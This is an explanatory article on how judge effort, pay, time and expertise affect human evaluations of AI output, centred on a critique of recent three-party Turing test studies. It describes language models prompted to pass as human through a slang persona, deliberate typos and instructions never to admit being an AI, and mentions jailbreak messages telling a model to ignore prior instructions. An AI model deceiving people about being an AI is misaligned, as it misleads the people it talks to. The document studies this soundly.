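# How judge attention and effort shape human evaluations of AI outputs

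## What a human evaluation measures and how effort enters it

In a human evaluation, people called judges assess what an AI system produces. Some judges are psychology students or professional translators. Many are crowd workers, who earn a fee per task on an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, and others are ordinary users who click on the better of two chatbot answers. Developers use the judges' verdicts to compare models, to train them, and to back claims of human parity, meaning that judges rate a system's output as highly as human work.

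Researchers rely on people partly because automatic scoring has a poor record. The usual metrics measure how closely the wording of generated text matches a human-written text. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) reviewed some twenty years of criticism of these metrics and doubted that anyone could trust the numbers outside a few uses, such as ranking translation systems. They also criticized human evaluation, because its results have high variance and others can rarely replicate them when teams document their methods as badly as they do.

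Part of that variance comes from the judges. A verdict depends on the output and on how much the judge knows, how much time they have, what they can earn and how hard they try. An evaluation score therefore reflects the judges and their working conditions as well as the model, so it can change with those conditions even when the model stays the same.

### The four tasks

The best-known task is to identify the human, as in a Turing test. An interrogator, who acts as the judge, exchanges typed messages with a witness, who may be a person or a machine. In the three-party form, the interrogator talks to one of each and then says which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) defines a system's win rate as the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. The interrogator's accuracy is the remaining share, so a 30% win rate means 70%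 accuracy.

Judges may instead have to identify the author of a finished text. They cannot ask questions, and all the evidence is on the page.

The most important task for training is choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. The recorded choice is called a preference label. There is no answer key, and two careful judges can disagree without either being wrong.

Finally, a judge may have to decide whether work such as a proof, a program, or a summary of a long document is correct. There is a right answer in this case, but finding it can take real effort, such as running the code or reading the source. A judge who skips that effort can still give a verdict, and no one can tell from the verdict alone that the judge skipped it.

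Most evaluations of generated text ask judges to rate the text itself. Gehrmann and colleagues contrast this with measuring how a text affects people who use it for a task, an approach that is harder to design and much rarer. They also distinguish choosing the best model from establishing how good it is. If judges prefer model A to model B in 70% of comparisons, they have identified the better model, but both may still be bad.

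### Scores, chance and agreement

Every accuracy figure needs a comparison with the chance level, the score that random guessing would produce. With two options it is 50%.

When judges label texts one at a time, accuracy alone can mislead, so researchers report two rates. The true positive rate is the share of AI texts that judges correctly flag as AI, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that they wrongly flag. Judges' ability to tell the two apart is measured by the gap between these rates, so a judge who flags everything shows no ability, because both rates are 100%. If judges flag 80% of AI texts and 30% of human texts, they are right 75% of the time on an even mix. But if only 100 of 1,000 texts come from a model, the same judges will flag 80 texts correctly and 270 wrongly. The same two rates apply when judges check work for errors, with errors in place of AI texts.

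Preference labels have no accuracy in this sense, so researchers use the agreement rate, which is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same item. Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so many studies report a corrected statistic such as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the chance level and 1 for complete agreement. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021) asked workers on Mechanical Turk which of two machine-written sentences sounded more natural. Kappa was 0.69 when one model was clearly worse and 0.27 when the models were close. When the team repeated the close comparison on another day, with the same sentences and instructions, kappa was 0.38.

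High agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Judges who all pick the longer answer agree perfectly, whatever the answers contain.

### How preference labels become a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training a language model to give answers that people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps:

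1. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's request.
2. They collect preference labels on pairs of answers, and use the labels to train a reward model. This second model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score for how good the answer is.
3. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

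Human judges supply the data for the second step. In the third, the reward model stands in for them.

The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

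When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a judge will prefer each one. With a gap of 1, the chance that the judge prefers the higher-scored answer is about 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judges' labels as closely as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would leave each prediction unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes from this that a reward model is a proxy and does not measure quality in absolute terms. On its account, the score represents whatever aspects of the answer the judge actually used. If judges went by a confident tone, the reward model learns to score confidence, and if many of them guessed, the gaps shrink.

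RLHF now has alternatives. Preference labels can come from AI systems as well as people, and Lambert describes a newer stage of training on verifiable rewards, for tasks where correctness can serve as the reward. RLHF remains the main method for style, tone and other qualities that developers find hard to specify. Because these qualities have no answer key, developers can't use one to identify careless judges.

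### Satisficing

Survey researchers studied low-effort answers long before people began rating chatbots. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) titled their paper *Satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling on a satisfactory solution instead of looking for the best one. They reasoned that because surveys demand a lot of thought for little reward, many people will give an answer that is merely acceptable. Krosnick developed the idea in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), which describes degrees of satisficing. A person may search memory and weigh the evidence in a partial or biased way, or may skip both steps. The resulting habits include agreeing with whatever the question asserts, giving different things the same rating, and choosing at random.

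In their 1987 study, Krosnick and Alwin looked for such habits in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. About a third of the 1,468 respondents had rated how important it is for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. Some of them may have meant their ratings, but the uniform answers also distorted the findings. Earlier research had found that parents who prize obedience care less about independence, yet in the full sample the correlation between the two was only −0.12. It strengthened to as much as −0.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed the people who differentiated least. Interest in the subject did not prevent the problem, since parents differentiated no more than people without children.

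Researchers need to intervene to tell laziness from sincere indifference. In *Instructional manipulation checks*, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) designed what most people now call an attention check, a question that looks like the others but instructs the reader to ignore the answer options and do something else. In their first study, 46% of 213 participants failed it. Participants also said what they would pay for a can of soda, after half read that it came from a fancy resort and half that it came from a run-down grocery store. People normally offer more when the soda comes from the resort. This effect was absent in the whole sample but clear among those who passed the check, who offered $3.04 for the resort soda and $2.05 for the grocery store soda. The difference in effect between those who passed and those who failed was not statistically significant, because the answers of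 those who failed varied so much.

In the second study, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the check at the start and made anyone who failed try again until they passed. The 35% who failed at first then showed the soda effect as clearly as everyone else, offering $3.23 for the resort's can and $2.13 for the store's, so they had been able to do the task all along. Asking people how motivated they were would not have identified them, since in the first study those who failed and those who passed reported almost the same motivation.

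Some survey respondents may not be people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific, a competitor, funded the work and has not released its detector to outside researchers. The study's lead author thought poor data from humans was the larger problem.

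### The arithmetic of guessing

A very simple model shows what inattention does to a score. Let a share a of judges pay attention, and let them be right with probability p. The others guess between two options, so they are right half the time. Then:

observed accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)/2

If 60% of judges are attentive (a = 0.6) and answer correctly 90% of the time (p = 0.9), while the rest guess and are right half the time, overall accuracy is 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74, or 74%. Someone who sees only the 74% may conclude that the task is fairly hard, even though attentive judges get it right 90% of the time.

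Subtracting one half from both sides gives a clearer form:

observed accuracy − 1/2 = a·(p − 1/2)

Guessing reduces the gap between every result and 50% in proportion to the share of judges who guess. As long as attentive judges do better than chance, guessing cannot bring the result below 50%.

Agreement between judges falls as well. If two independent judges each pick the favoured answer with probability 0.9, they agree 82% of the time. If that probability drops to 0.74, they agree 62% of the time, and a researcher could easily mistake the added disagreement for a real difference in taste.

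A single score cannot separate a, the share of judges who are paying attention, from p, the accuracy of an attentive judge. A score of 74% could come from fully attentive judges with p = 0.74, or from a crowd in which 48% never err and the rest guess. Researchers therefore mix in golden questions, which are items with a known answer. If attentive judges always get these right, accuracy on them is (1 + a)/2, so a score of 80% implies that 60% of judges are paying attention. This estimate assumes that judges try equally hard on both kinds of item, which they may not do if they can spot the golden questions.

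A manipulation check applies the same logic to a whole experiment by including a condition with a known right answer, to show that judges can and do perform the task. Jones and Bergen needed one because a machine could reach a 50% win rate if interrogators simply guessed. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which won only 23% of its games. The interrogators were therefore right in 77% of those games, and by the formula, at least 54% of their verdicts were attentive if the rest were pure guesses. The check does not show that interrogators worked hard enough to identify a better machine.

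Real judges who save effort often rely on a shortcut cue, an easily noticed feature such as slang, length or a confident tone, instead of guessing or making a harder check. If q is the probability that the cue points to the right answer, the formula becomes a·p + (1 − a)·q. When q is above one half, the cue works better than guessing. When q is 0.2 and 40% of judges follow the cue, accuracy drops from the 74% of the earlier example to 62%. If 70% follow it, accuracy is 41%, which is worse than chance. Guessing alone cannot produce accuracy well below chance, so it cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in the same experiment.

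Random errors fall in both directions and cancel out over many judgements, but the more random the judgements are, the more labels an evaluation needs. In simulations by Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues, a judge picks the better text with probability (1 + c·d)/2, where c is the judge's capability and d is how far apart the two texts are. If either is zero, the choice is random. Halving the average value of d, from 0.25 to 0.125, raised the number of labels needed to name the better model with 99.9% confidence from 338 to 1,440. Halving attention has much the same effect, so an evaluation in which half the judges guess needs roughly four times the labels. Systematic errors all point one way, so collecting more labels makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

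### Effort, time, pay and expertise

Effort is the time and thought a judge puts into a judgement. The time allowed is a limit the researchers set. An incentive is whatever the judge gains by doing well, and expertise is the relevant knowledge or practice the judge already has. Studies often change several of these at once. If a team replaces crowd workers with salaried specialists, it changes expertise and pay, and probably time too, so it can't tell which change caused any improvement in scores.

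Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied what people earned for performing well. They treated effort as labour and knowledge as "cognitive capital", and asked what each task required. Pay helps when it increases effort and the extra effort improves the result. In one experiment on remembering items from an auditor's checklist, payment made people work about three minutes longer and recall 12.0 items instead of 9.8. It barely helped them recognise items on a list, where trying harder makes little difference. Payment can also make performance worse. In a task that involved predicting which students won honours, people were given a formula that was right 70% of the time. They were right in 66% of cases without pay and 63% with it, because those who were paid tended to abandon the formula for their own judgement.

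Camerer and Hogarth most often found that financial incentives did not change average performance, although the spread of answers often narrowed. They call their selection of studies informal, so their tally is only a rough guide. Their point about knowledge is more reliable. Expertise takes years to build, so a bonus in a one-hour session cannot provide it.

Time is an equally poor measure of effort. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, where some researchers block answers that arrive too quickly. Workers said they often do other things until the minimum time has passed. In the survey, 73.0% said a bonus makes them try harder, but one worker warned that extremely high pay causes rushing, because everybody wants to finish as many tasks as possible before the batch runs out. These are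 self-reports, and workers have an interest in better pay.

A typical rating job pays per judgement, which puts pressure on workers to answer quickly. In a 2021 study, Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues paid $0.02 per comparison and estimated that each would take 8 seconds, so a worker could complete 450 comparisons and earn $9 in an hour. They chose this rate to exceed the US federal minimum wage. It was generous for the platform, where the median worker earned $1.77 an hour, according to earlier research cited by Huang and colleagues. A full experiment of 5,000 judgements cost $100 in fees to workers. The team admitted only people with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, and paid them regardless of their answers.

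The sentences had at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, so eight seconds was about enough to read two of them once. The fee was the same for every comparison, however long it took. A worker who spent 24 seconds on each pair would have earned $3 an hour, and one who clicked after 4 seconds would have earned $18.

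## The five-minute Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed

Interrogators in a Turing test who earn the same fee whatever their verdict also have a reason to save effort. They can chat idly for a few minutes and then pick a witness. This could affect the best-known evidence that people cannot tell a machine from a human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) reported that interrogators picked GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, over a real person in 73% of games. The paper, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026, reports the five-minute experiments from the 2025 preprint and adds a replication with a longer time limit. In the preprint, Jones and Bergen called their results the first empirical evidence that any artificial system passes a standard three-party Turing test.

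### How the games worked

The three-party form fixes a weakness in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each interrogator talked to a single witness and said whether it was human. Interrogators called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time. The 54% is hard to interpret because an interrogator in that format can call nearly everyone human, and interrogators did give real people that label more often than GPT-4. In the three-party form, every game has exactly one human and one machine, so a general readiness to say "human" no longer helps the machine.

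For the new study, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers on Prolific. The students received course credit, and the Prolific workers received a flat $13.75 for about 50 minutes, or $16.50 an hour. This is good pay for crowd work, but nobody earned more for a correct verdict.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw a split screen that looked like a messaging app, with a person in one panel and an AI system in the other, and sent the first message in both conversations. No message could exceed 300 characters. The software delayed each AI message based on its length and the length of the message before it, to roughly match the time a person would take to read and type. After five minutes, or sooner if they wished, interrogators said which witness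 was human, how confident they were, and why. They never learned whether they were right.

After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and the median conversation had 8 messages, so a typical interrogator sent each witness about four.

Besides GPT-4.5 and ELIZA, the AI witnesses were Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Jones and Bergen ran GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with two prompts each. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the game's rules, recent news, and facts that the human witnesses would know, such as the Prolific payment or that term's psychology courses. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this character, along with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa,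 after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

Much of the work was suppressing the models' usual manner. In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, Jones said that a convincing witness has to write in fragments, as people do when they text. Spelling mistakes were harder to get right. A model told to make them misspells every word, and the mistakes don't look like typos from hitting the wrong key.

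Across four rounds each interrogator faced GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of these two models without it, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. The win rates, with the number of games in brackets, were:

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 72.8% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 56.3% |
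| LLaMa, no persona | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 21.6% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups, while LLaMa did so only on Prolific. The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, and without it GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how. GPT-4o never played with the persona, so these figures describe pairings of a model with a prompt and cannot rank the models themselves, as *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) points out.

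The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers against every witness, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground with each other, such as campus lunch spots and current slang. The students may also have tried harder or had more practice with this kind of chat. The groups differed in age (means of 21 and 39), setting and reward, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

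### What interrogators asked

Interrogators mostly made small talk. They asked about daily activities or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. (A game could fall into several categories.) In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. In 13% they tested whether the witness knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the screen. They tested knowledge or reasoning, including knowledge of current events, in only 12%.

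The approaches associated with the most accurate verdicts were rarer. Some interrogators typed nonsense or said something bizarre to see how each witness would react. Others tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as one telling it to ignore everything it had read so far. A model may obey a message that a person would find odd. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Jones and Bergen note that training data contain plenty of writing about experiences such as being in love.

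Interrogators chose their own strategies, and those who thought of a jailbreak may have been better judges in other ways, so typing nonsense might not have helped everyone. Choice of questions also cannot fully explain why undergraduates were more accurate than Prolific workers. The undergraduates asked more about logic and mathematics, and the Prolific workers more about emotional and taboo subjects, but the undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies.

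Of the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts, 27% concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or a casual phrase, and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Many of the reasons were gut feelings. Verdicts were most accurate when they were based on how directly a witness dealt with questions or on a gap in its knowledge. One interrogator judged a witness human because it didn't know something the interrogator thought any AI should know.

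Judging by style is a shortcut, and in these games the persona prompt misled the interrogators who relied on it. Anyone who expected an AI to write like a polite assistant would take slang and lower-case fragments as signs of a person. The same expectation helped ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Some interrogators judged it to be human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

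### Did the interrogators try?

Some readers of the published transcripts, which contain a lot of idle chat about television and college courses, objected that the experiment shows little about whether a model can fool someone who is trying to unmask it. They argued that participants wanted their credit or fee, so they sent a few friendly messages and picked an answer. The design partly supports this objection, because participants got no reward for accuracy and four messages per witness allows little questioning.

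The simplest version of the objection is that interrogators were guessing. A guesser would pick ELIZA half the time, so even if everyone who contributed to ELIZA's 23% win rate was guessing, no more than 46% of interrogators were guessers.

Now suppose the same 46% guessed when they faced GPT-4.5. They would account for 23 percentage points of its 73% win rate. The other 50 points must come from the 54% who were not guessing, so if x is the rate at which those people chose GPT-4.5:

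0.73 = 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × x, which gives x ≈ 0.93

The more interrogators guessed, the more one-sided the remaining verdicts must have been. Interrogators who were not guessing took the machine for the human about 93% of the time.

This calculation assumes that guessers pick each witness equally often. It also counts everyone who chose ELIZA as a guesser, but some of them gave reasons, so the true share of guessers was probably below 46%. A more doubtful assumption is that people guessed as often against GPT-4.5 as against ELIZA. Jones and Bergen assigned the witnesses at random, so the interrogators were comparable, but their effort may still have differed. Someone who is half paying attention may spot ELIZA because it is clumsy, but might give up and guess when both witnesses write fluently.

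Using only GPT-4.5's win rate avoids that assumption but gives a looser limit. If a share g of the interrogators in GPT-4.5's games guessed at random, they picked it as the human in g/2 of all its games, and the other interrogators did so in at most 1 − g. Its win rate therefore cannot exceed 1 − g/2, so a win rate of 73% means that g is at most 54%. Reaching that limit would require every interrogator who wasn't guessing to pick the machine. Among Prolific workers alone, the limit on guessing is 55% based on ELIZA's win rate, but 49% based on GPT-4.5's. Sampling error could explain a difference that small, but the difference also fits the evidence that some people chose ELIZA on purpose.

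Guessing cannot explain the 73%, but shallow questioning might. An interrogator could ask both witnesses what they are studying, get a breezy reply from one and a stiff reply from the other, and pick the breezy one as human. That interrogator is applying a rule rather than guessing, and the rule will favour the persona nearly every time. The ELIZA check does not detect this kind of judging, because even casual questions tend to reveal that ELIZA is a machine.

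Low effort by the human witnesses could have had the same effect. They too earned a flat reward whether or not the interrogator believed them, and a witness who sends short, dull replies makes the model look better by comparison. GPT-4.5 had detailed instructions on what persona to adopt, while the witnesses had only the game's instructions. Jones and Bergen concede that humans might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

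In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked automated judges, which do not get bored, to identify the human witness in 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that works from how predictable the wording is, was right for 89% of the pairs. The original interrogators had been right for 55%, and for only 40% of the pairs in which the machine had a persona. The transcripts therefore contained evidence of which witness was human, but much of what GPTZero uses is statistical and hard for a person reading a chat window to compute.

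Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model that read the transcripts and judged them, is a closer comparison to a human judge. It was right 96% of the time when the AI witness had no persona and 59% when it had one. Hager and colleagues also report that it never mistook ELIZA for a person. Humans were right 69% of the time when there was no persona, so closer reading would have helped them a good deal in that condition. With a persona, even a very capable reader did only modestly better than chance, perhaps because the interrogators' questions had drawn out so little that could give the machine away. A careful human could still score higher than Opus, which may share people's assumptions about how a machine writes and, unlike an interrogator, could not ask further questions.

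### Fifteen minutes instead of five

More time is one remedy for shallow questioning. In posts that Popular AI quotes, Jones wrote that five minutes feels quite short. The journal paper describes a third experiment with 15-minute games. Jones and Bergen recruited 205 participants on Prolific, who played 396 games. Interrogators could no longer finish early, and the median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. Each person played four rounds, two as interrogator.

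OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the team used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150), only marginally above chance after correcting for running several tests. LLaMa with the persona won 56% (84 of 151) and ELIZA won 17% (16 of 95). As before, if everyone who picked ELIZA was guessing, guessers were at most 34% of the interrogators, and the others still chose GPT-5 about 64% of the time.

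The top win rate on Prolific was 76% in the five-minute games and 59% in the longer ones. This drop doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the leading model also changed from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which may play the character less well.

LLaMa and ELIZA offer a cleaner comparison, since both played on Prolific at both lengths. With more time, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Both falls are what one would expect if extra time helped judges, but neither is statistically significant on its own. For LLaMa, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The longer games also had different participants, who played at a later date and did half as many rounds.

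In the five-minute games, verdicts were slightly more accurate overall when games lasted longer, but the difference was not significant. The link was significant for LLaMa, while for ELIZA longer games went with less accurate verdicts. However, interrogators chose when to stop, and people who have already spotted a machine have little reason to continue. In the 15-minute games, where everyone had the same time, accuracy did not vary with the number of messages.

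The replication makes it unlikely that ten more minutes alone would let interrogators reliably identify the human, which is a strong version of the time objection. It leaves open whether they would do so if they used those minutes differently, instead of continuing to chat about topics such as hobbies.

### Why "not significantly below 50%" is not equivalence

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if interrogators do not identify the human significantly more often than chance. This standard treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence that there is no difference, but a study can be too small to detect a real difference.

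For example, LLaMa with the persona won 49 of its 108 games with undergraduates, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55%. The interval includes 50%, so the result is not significantly below chance. But it also includes 36%, and if that were the true rate, undergraduates would identify the human 64% of the time. The sample is too small to distinguish between these two possibilities.

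The result for GPT-4.5 without a persona is harder to interpret. Prolific judges picked it as the human in 32 of 76 games, or 42%, with an interval from about 32% to 53%. Jones and Bergen describe this win rate as indistinguishable from that of humans. But undergraduates judging the same model, given nearly the same prompt, picked it as the human in only 28% of games.

A rule like this favours the machine in small studies, because fewer games produce a wider interval, which is more likely to include 50%. To claim equivalence, researchers need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 5 percentage points either way, and then collect enough games to show that the whole interval lies between 45% and 55%. With a 95% interval, that takes about 385 games against a single AI witness even if the observed rate is exactly 50%, and no witness in either experiment had that many.

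Jones and Bergen recognise that their criterion requires confirming a null result. They answer that ELIZA's low win rate shows the participants and the format could reveal a difference between human and machine. This is a fair reply to the charge that nobody was paying attention at all, but it is weaker evidence of equivalence. ELIZA was 27 points below chance, and a design that reveals a gap of that size can still miss one of 10 points.

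Judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time, with an interval from about 67% to 78%. Because that whole range is well above 50%, Jones and Bergen treat the result as more robust evidence than a tie, which would depend on a null result. But a win rate this high also means that the verdicts do distinguish the two witnesses, in the wrong direction. Someone who reversed every verdict would be right 73% of the time. In posts that Popular AI quotes, Jones called a win rate above that of humans "hard to interpret".

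According to the published paper, interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AIs behave. Real people differ in how well they fit the idea of a person, so two humans playing against each other would not always split their games evenly. A machine can win more often than it loses by fitting that idea better than most people do. This seems right, and it means the 73% depends partly on what these interrogators expected of an AI in 2025. If people learn that models can write in slang, the same persona may stop working.

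### Turing's "average interrogator"

A win rate of 50% is a stricter standard than any Alan Turing wrote down. Popular Science quotes his prediction, from the 1950 paper that introduced the test, that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an "average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. A machine would need to win only 30% of its games to fulfill that prediction.

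By the 30% measure, Turing's prediction has come true, about 25 years late. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa exceed 30% even without the persona when the two groups are combined, although each falls just short among the undergraduates. The standard is high enough to exclude ELIZA, a program from 1966, which scored 23%. However, Turing was making a forecast and did not say that 30% would count as a pass. The five minutes come from the same sentence, and Jones and Bergen read them as a suggested length for the test, though Jones told Popular Science that Turing was not laying out a methodology and gave no rule about how long a game should last.

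The phrase also bears on who should judge. Jones and Bergen answer the complaint that ordinary students and crowd workers are too easy to fool by saying that Turing never specified whether interrogators should be laypeople or experts, or what incentives they should have. They chose what they regard as the standard version, in which a layperson and a machine each try to convince a lay interrogator. This is a reasonable test of Turing's forecast, but an average is the wrong statistic for finding out whether anyone can tell the difference. Suppose one interrogator in five always identified the human, and the rest chose the machine 62.5% of the time. The machine's overall win rate would be exactly 50%, so it would look indistinguishable from a person even though a fifth of the judges were never wrong.

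The five-minute experiments could not have identified people who reliably unmask models, because each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona at most once, and a single correct verdict might reflect skill or luck. Jones and Bergen found that age, self-reported knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no consistent effect on accuracy across the two groups, and none of the traits they measured predicted accuracy in the 15-minute games. This is some evidence that familiarity alone doesn't protect people from being fooled, but describing oneself as knowledgeable on a survey is different from having practised unmasking models.

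Jones and Bergen say these questions remain to be tested. They suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably tell people from machines, testing whether incentives make interrogators more discriminating, and letting interrogators practise with feedback. Other researchers have run Turing tests that paid bonuses for correct verdicts, removed the time limit or gave finished transcripts to new readers.

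## Turing tests that changed the time, pay or judges

Jones and Bergen gave their interrogators five minutes and rewarded them equally whether they were right or wrong. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, think such conditions make the test too easy for the machine. They note that the interrogators also took no quiz on the rules, and they suspect a problem with any setting in which about a quarter of interrogators take ELIZA for a person. To see how much the conditions matter, they gave the same AI model a weak test and a stronger one.

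### A bonus, a quiz and a second chat

The players were US workers on Mechanical Turk with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 99%. In the simple test, a worker chatted for two minutes in a single window and then said whether the other party was a human or an AI. The other party was always an AI, and the worker was paid $0.50 regardless of the answer.

In the enhanced test, the interrogator had five minutes to question an AI in one window and a human witness in another. Both people read instructions for their role and then took a short quiz, which Rahimov and colleagues used to filter out anyone who wasn't paying attention. The fee was again $0.50, but both earned another $0.50 if the interrogator identified the human correctly. This gave the human witness a financial reason to be convincing, which the witnesses in Jones and Bergen's games lacked.

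The AI was Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Rahimov and colleagues ran it both without special instructions and with a persona prompt, in which they told it to behave like a person with emotions and quirks, make occasional typos and never admit to being an AI.

| AI witness | Correct in simple test | Correct in enhanced test | Chi-squared as printed | Chi-squared from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
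| No persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) | 4.97 | 6.21 |
| Persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) | 6.21 | 5.24 |

Accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher in the enhanced test, with or without the persona. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the type of test made no difference. For four counts a, b, c and d that add up to N, it is:

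χ² = N(ad − bc)² / (product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

Without the persona, this formula gives 70 × (28×2 − 13×27)² / (41 × 29 × 55 × 15) = 6.21. Rahimov and colleagues report that value for the comparison with the persona instead, and their other value, 4.97, matches neither comparison, even with the usual correction for small samples. These errors don't change their conclusion, because the recomputed p-values are about 0.013 and 0.022, both below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The size of the improvement is much less certain. With the persona, it was 27 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 49.

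The bonus may not explain why interrogators were more accurate in the enhanced test, because several other things changed at the same time. Interrogators had more than twice as long, they could compare two witnesses, they had passed a quiz, and the human witness was trying to help them. Hourly pay also fell. The simple test took about 3 minutes 24 seconds including a survey, which works out at $8.80 an hour. The enhanced test took almost 9 minutes, so even interrogators who won the bonus earned only about $6.70 an hour. If money made interrogators more accurate, it was because part of their pay depended on the verdict.

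The two accuracy figures are also on different scales. No one in the simple test talked to a human, so a suspicious worker who always answered "AI" would score 100%, and there is no false positive rate to compare with the true positive rate. The enhanced test uses the three-party form, which doesn't reward general suspicion.

Comparing two witnesses is also easier than judging one. Under signal detection theory, a standard account of how people tell two kinds of thing apart, a judge who correctly identifies 68% of witnesses seen singly, with no bias towards either answer, should be right roughly 75% of the time when a human and a machine are side by side. On those assumptions, the second window alone would produce about 7 of the 25 points gained without the persona, even if judges tried no harder.

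The best sign of extra effort is the length of the conversations. Rahimov and colleagues report 14 messages per conversation, against a median of 8 in Jones and Bergen's games, which had the same five-minute limit. Jones and Bergen also delayed the AI's replies, so effort may not explain the whole difference. The extra messages were not especially probing. With the persona, the most common topic was the weather, which came up in 11 of 31 conversations, and interrogators who discussed it were right 73% of the time. Those who discussed less common topics, such as humour or logic, were right 83% of the time, but there were so few of these conversations that this must mean five out of six.

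These results are for a model with one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The larger Llama model in Jones and Bergen's study had 405 billion. Even so, interrogators who were offered a bonus, given a quiz and paired with a cooperative witness failed to identify the small model as a machine in 29% of games when it had a persona.

### Games with no time limit

In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025, revised August 2026), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues removed the time limit. The participants were members of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each interrogator sat alone in a laboratory with two laptops, chatting with a person in another room on one and with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on the other. Everyone practised with the chat program first. Interrogators could stop whenever they liked, and then used sticky notes to label one laptop "computer" and the other "human".

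Each person took part once, in a single role. Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from computer science and philosophy from these games because Turing had said the interrogator should not be an expert on machines.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran the parlour game with which Turing introduced his idea. A man pretends to be a woman, a woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to say which is which. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine in the man's place, so the researchers used the error rate in the man–woman game as the pass mark, instead of 50%.

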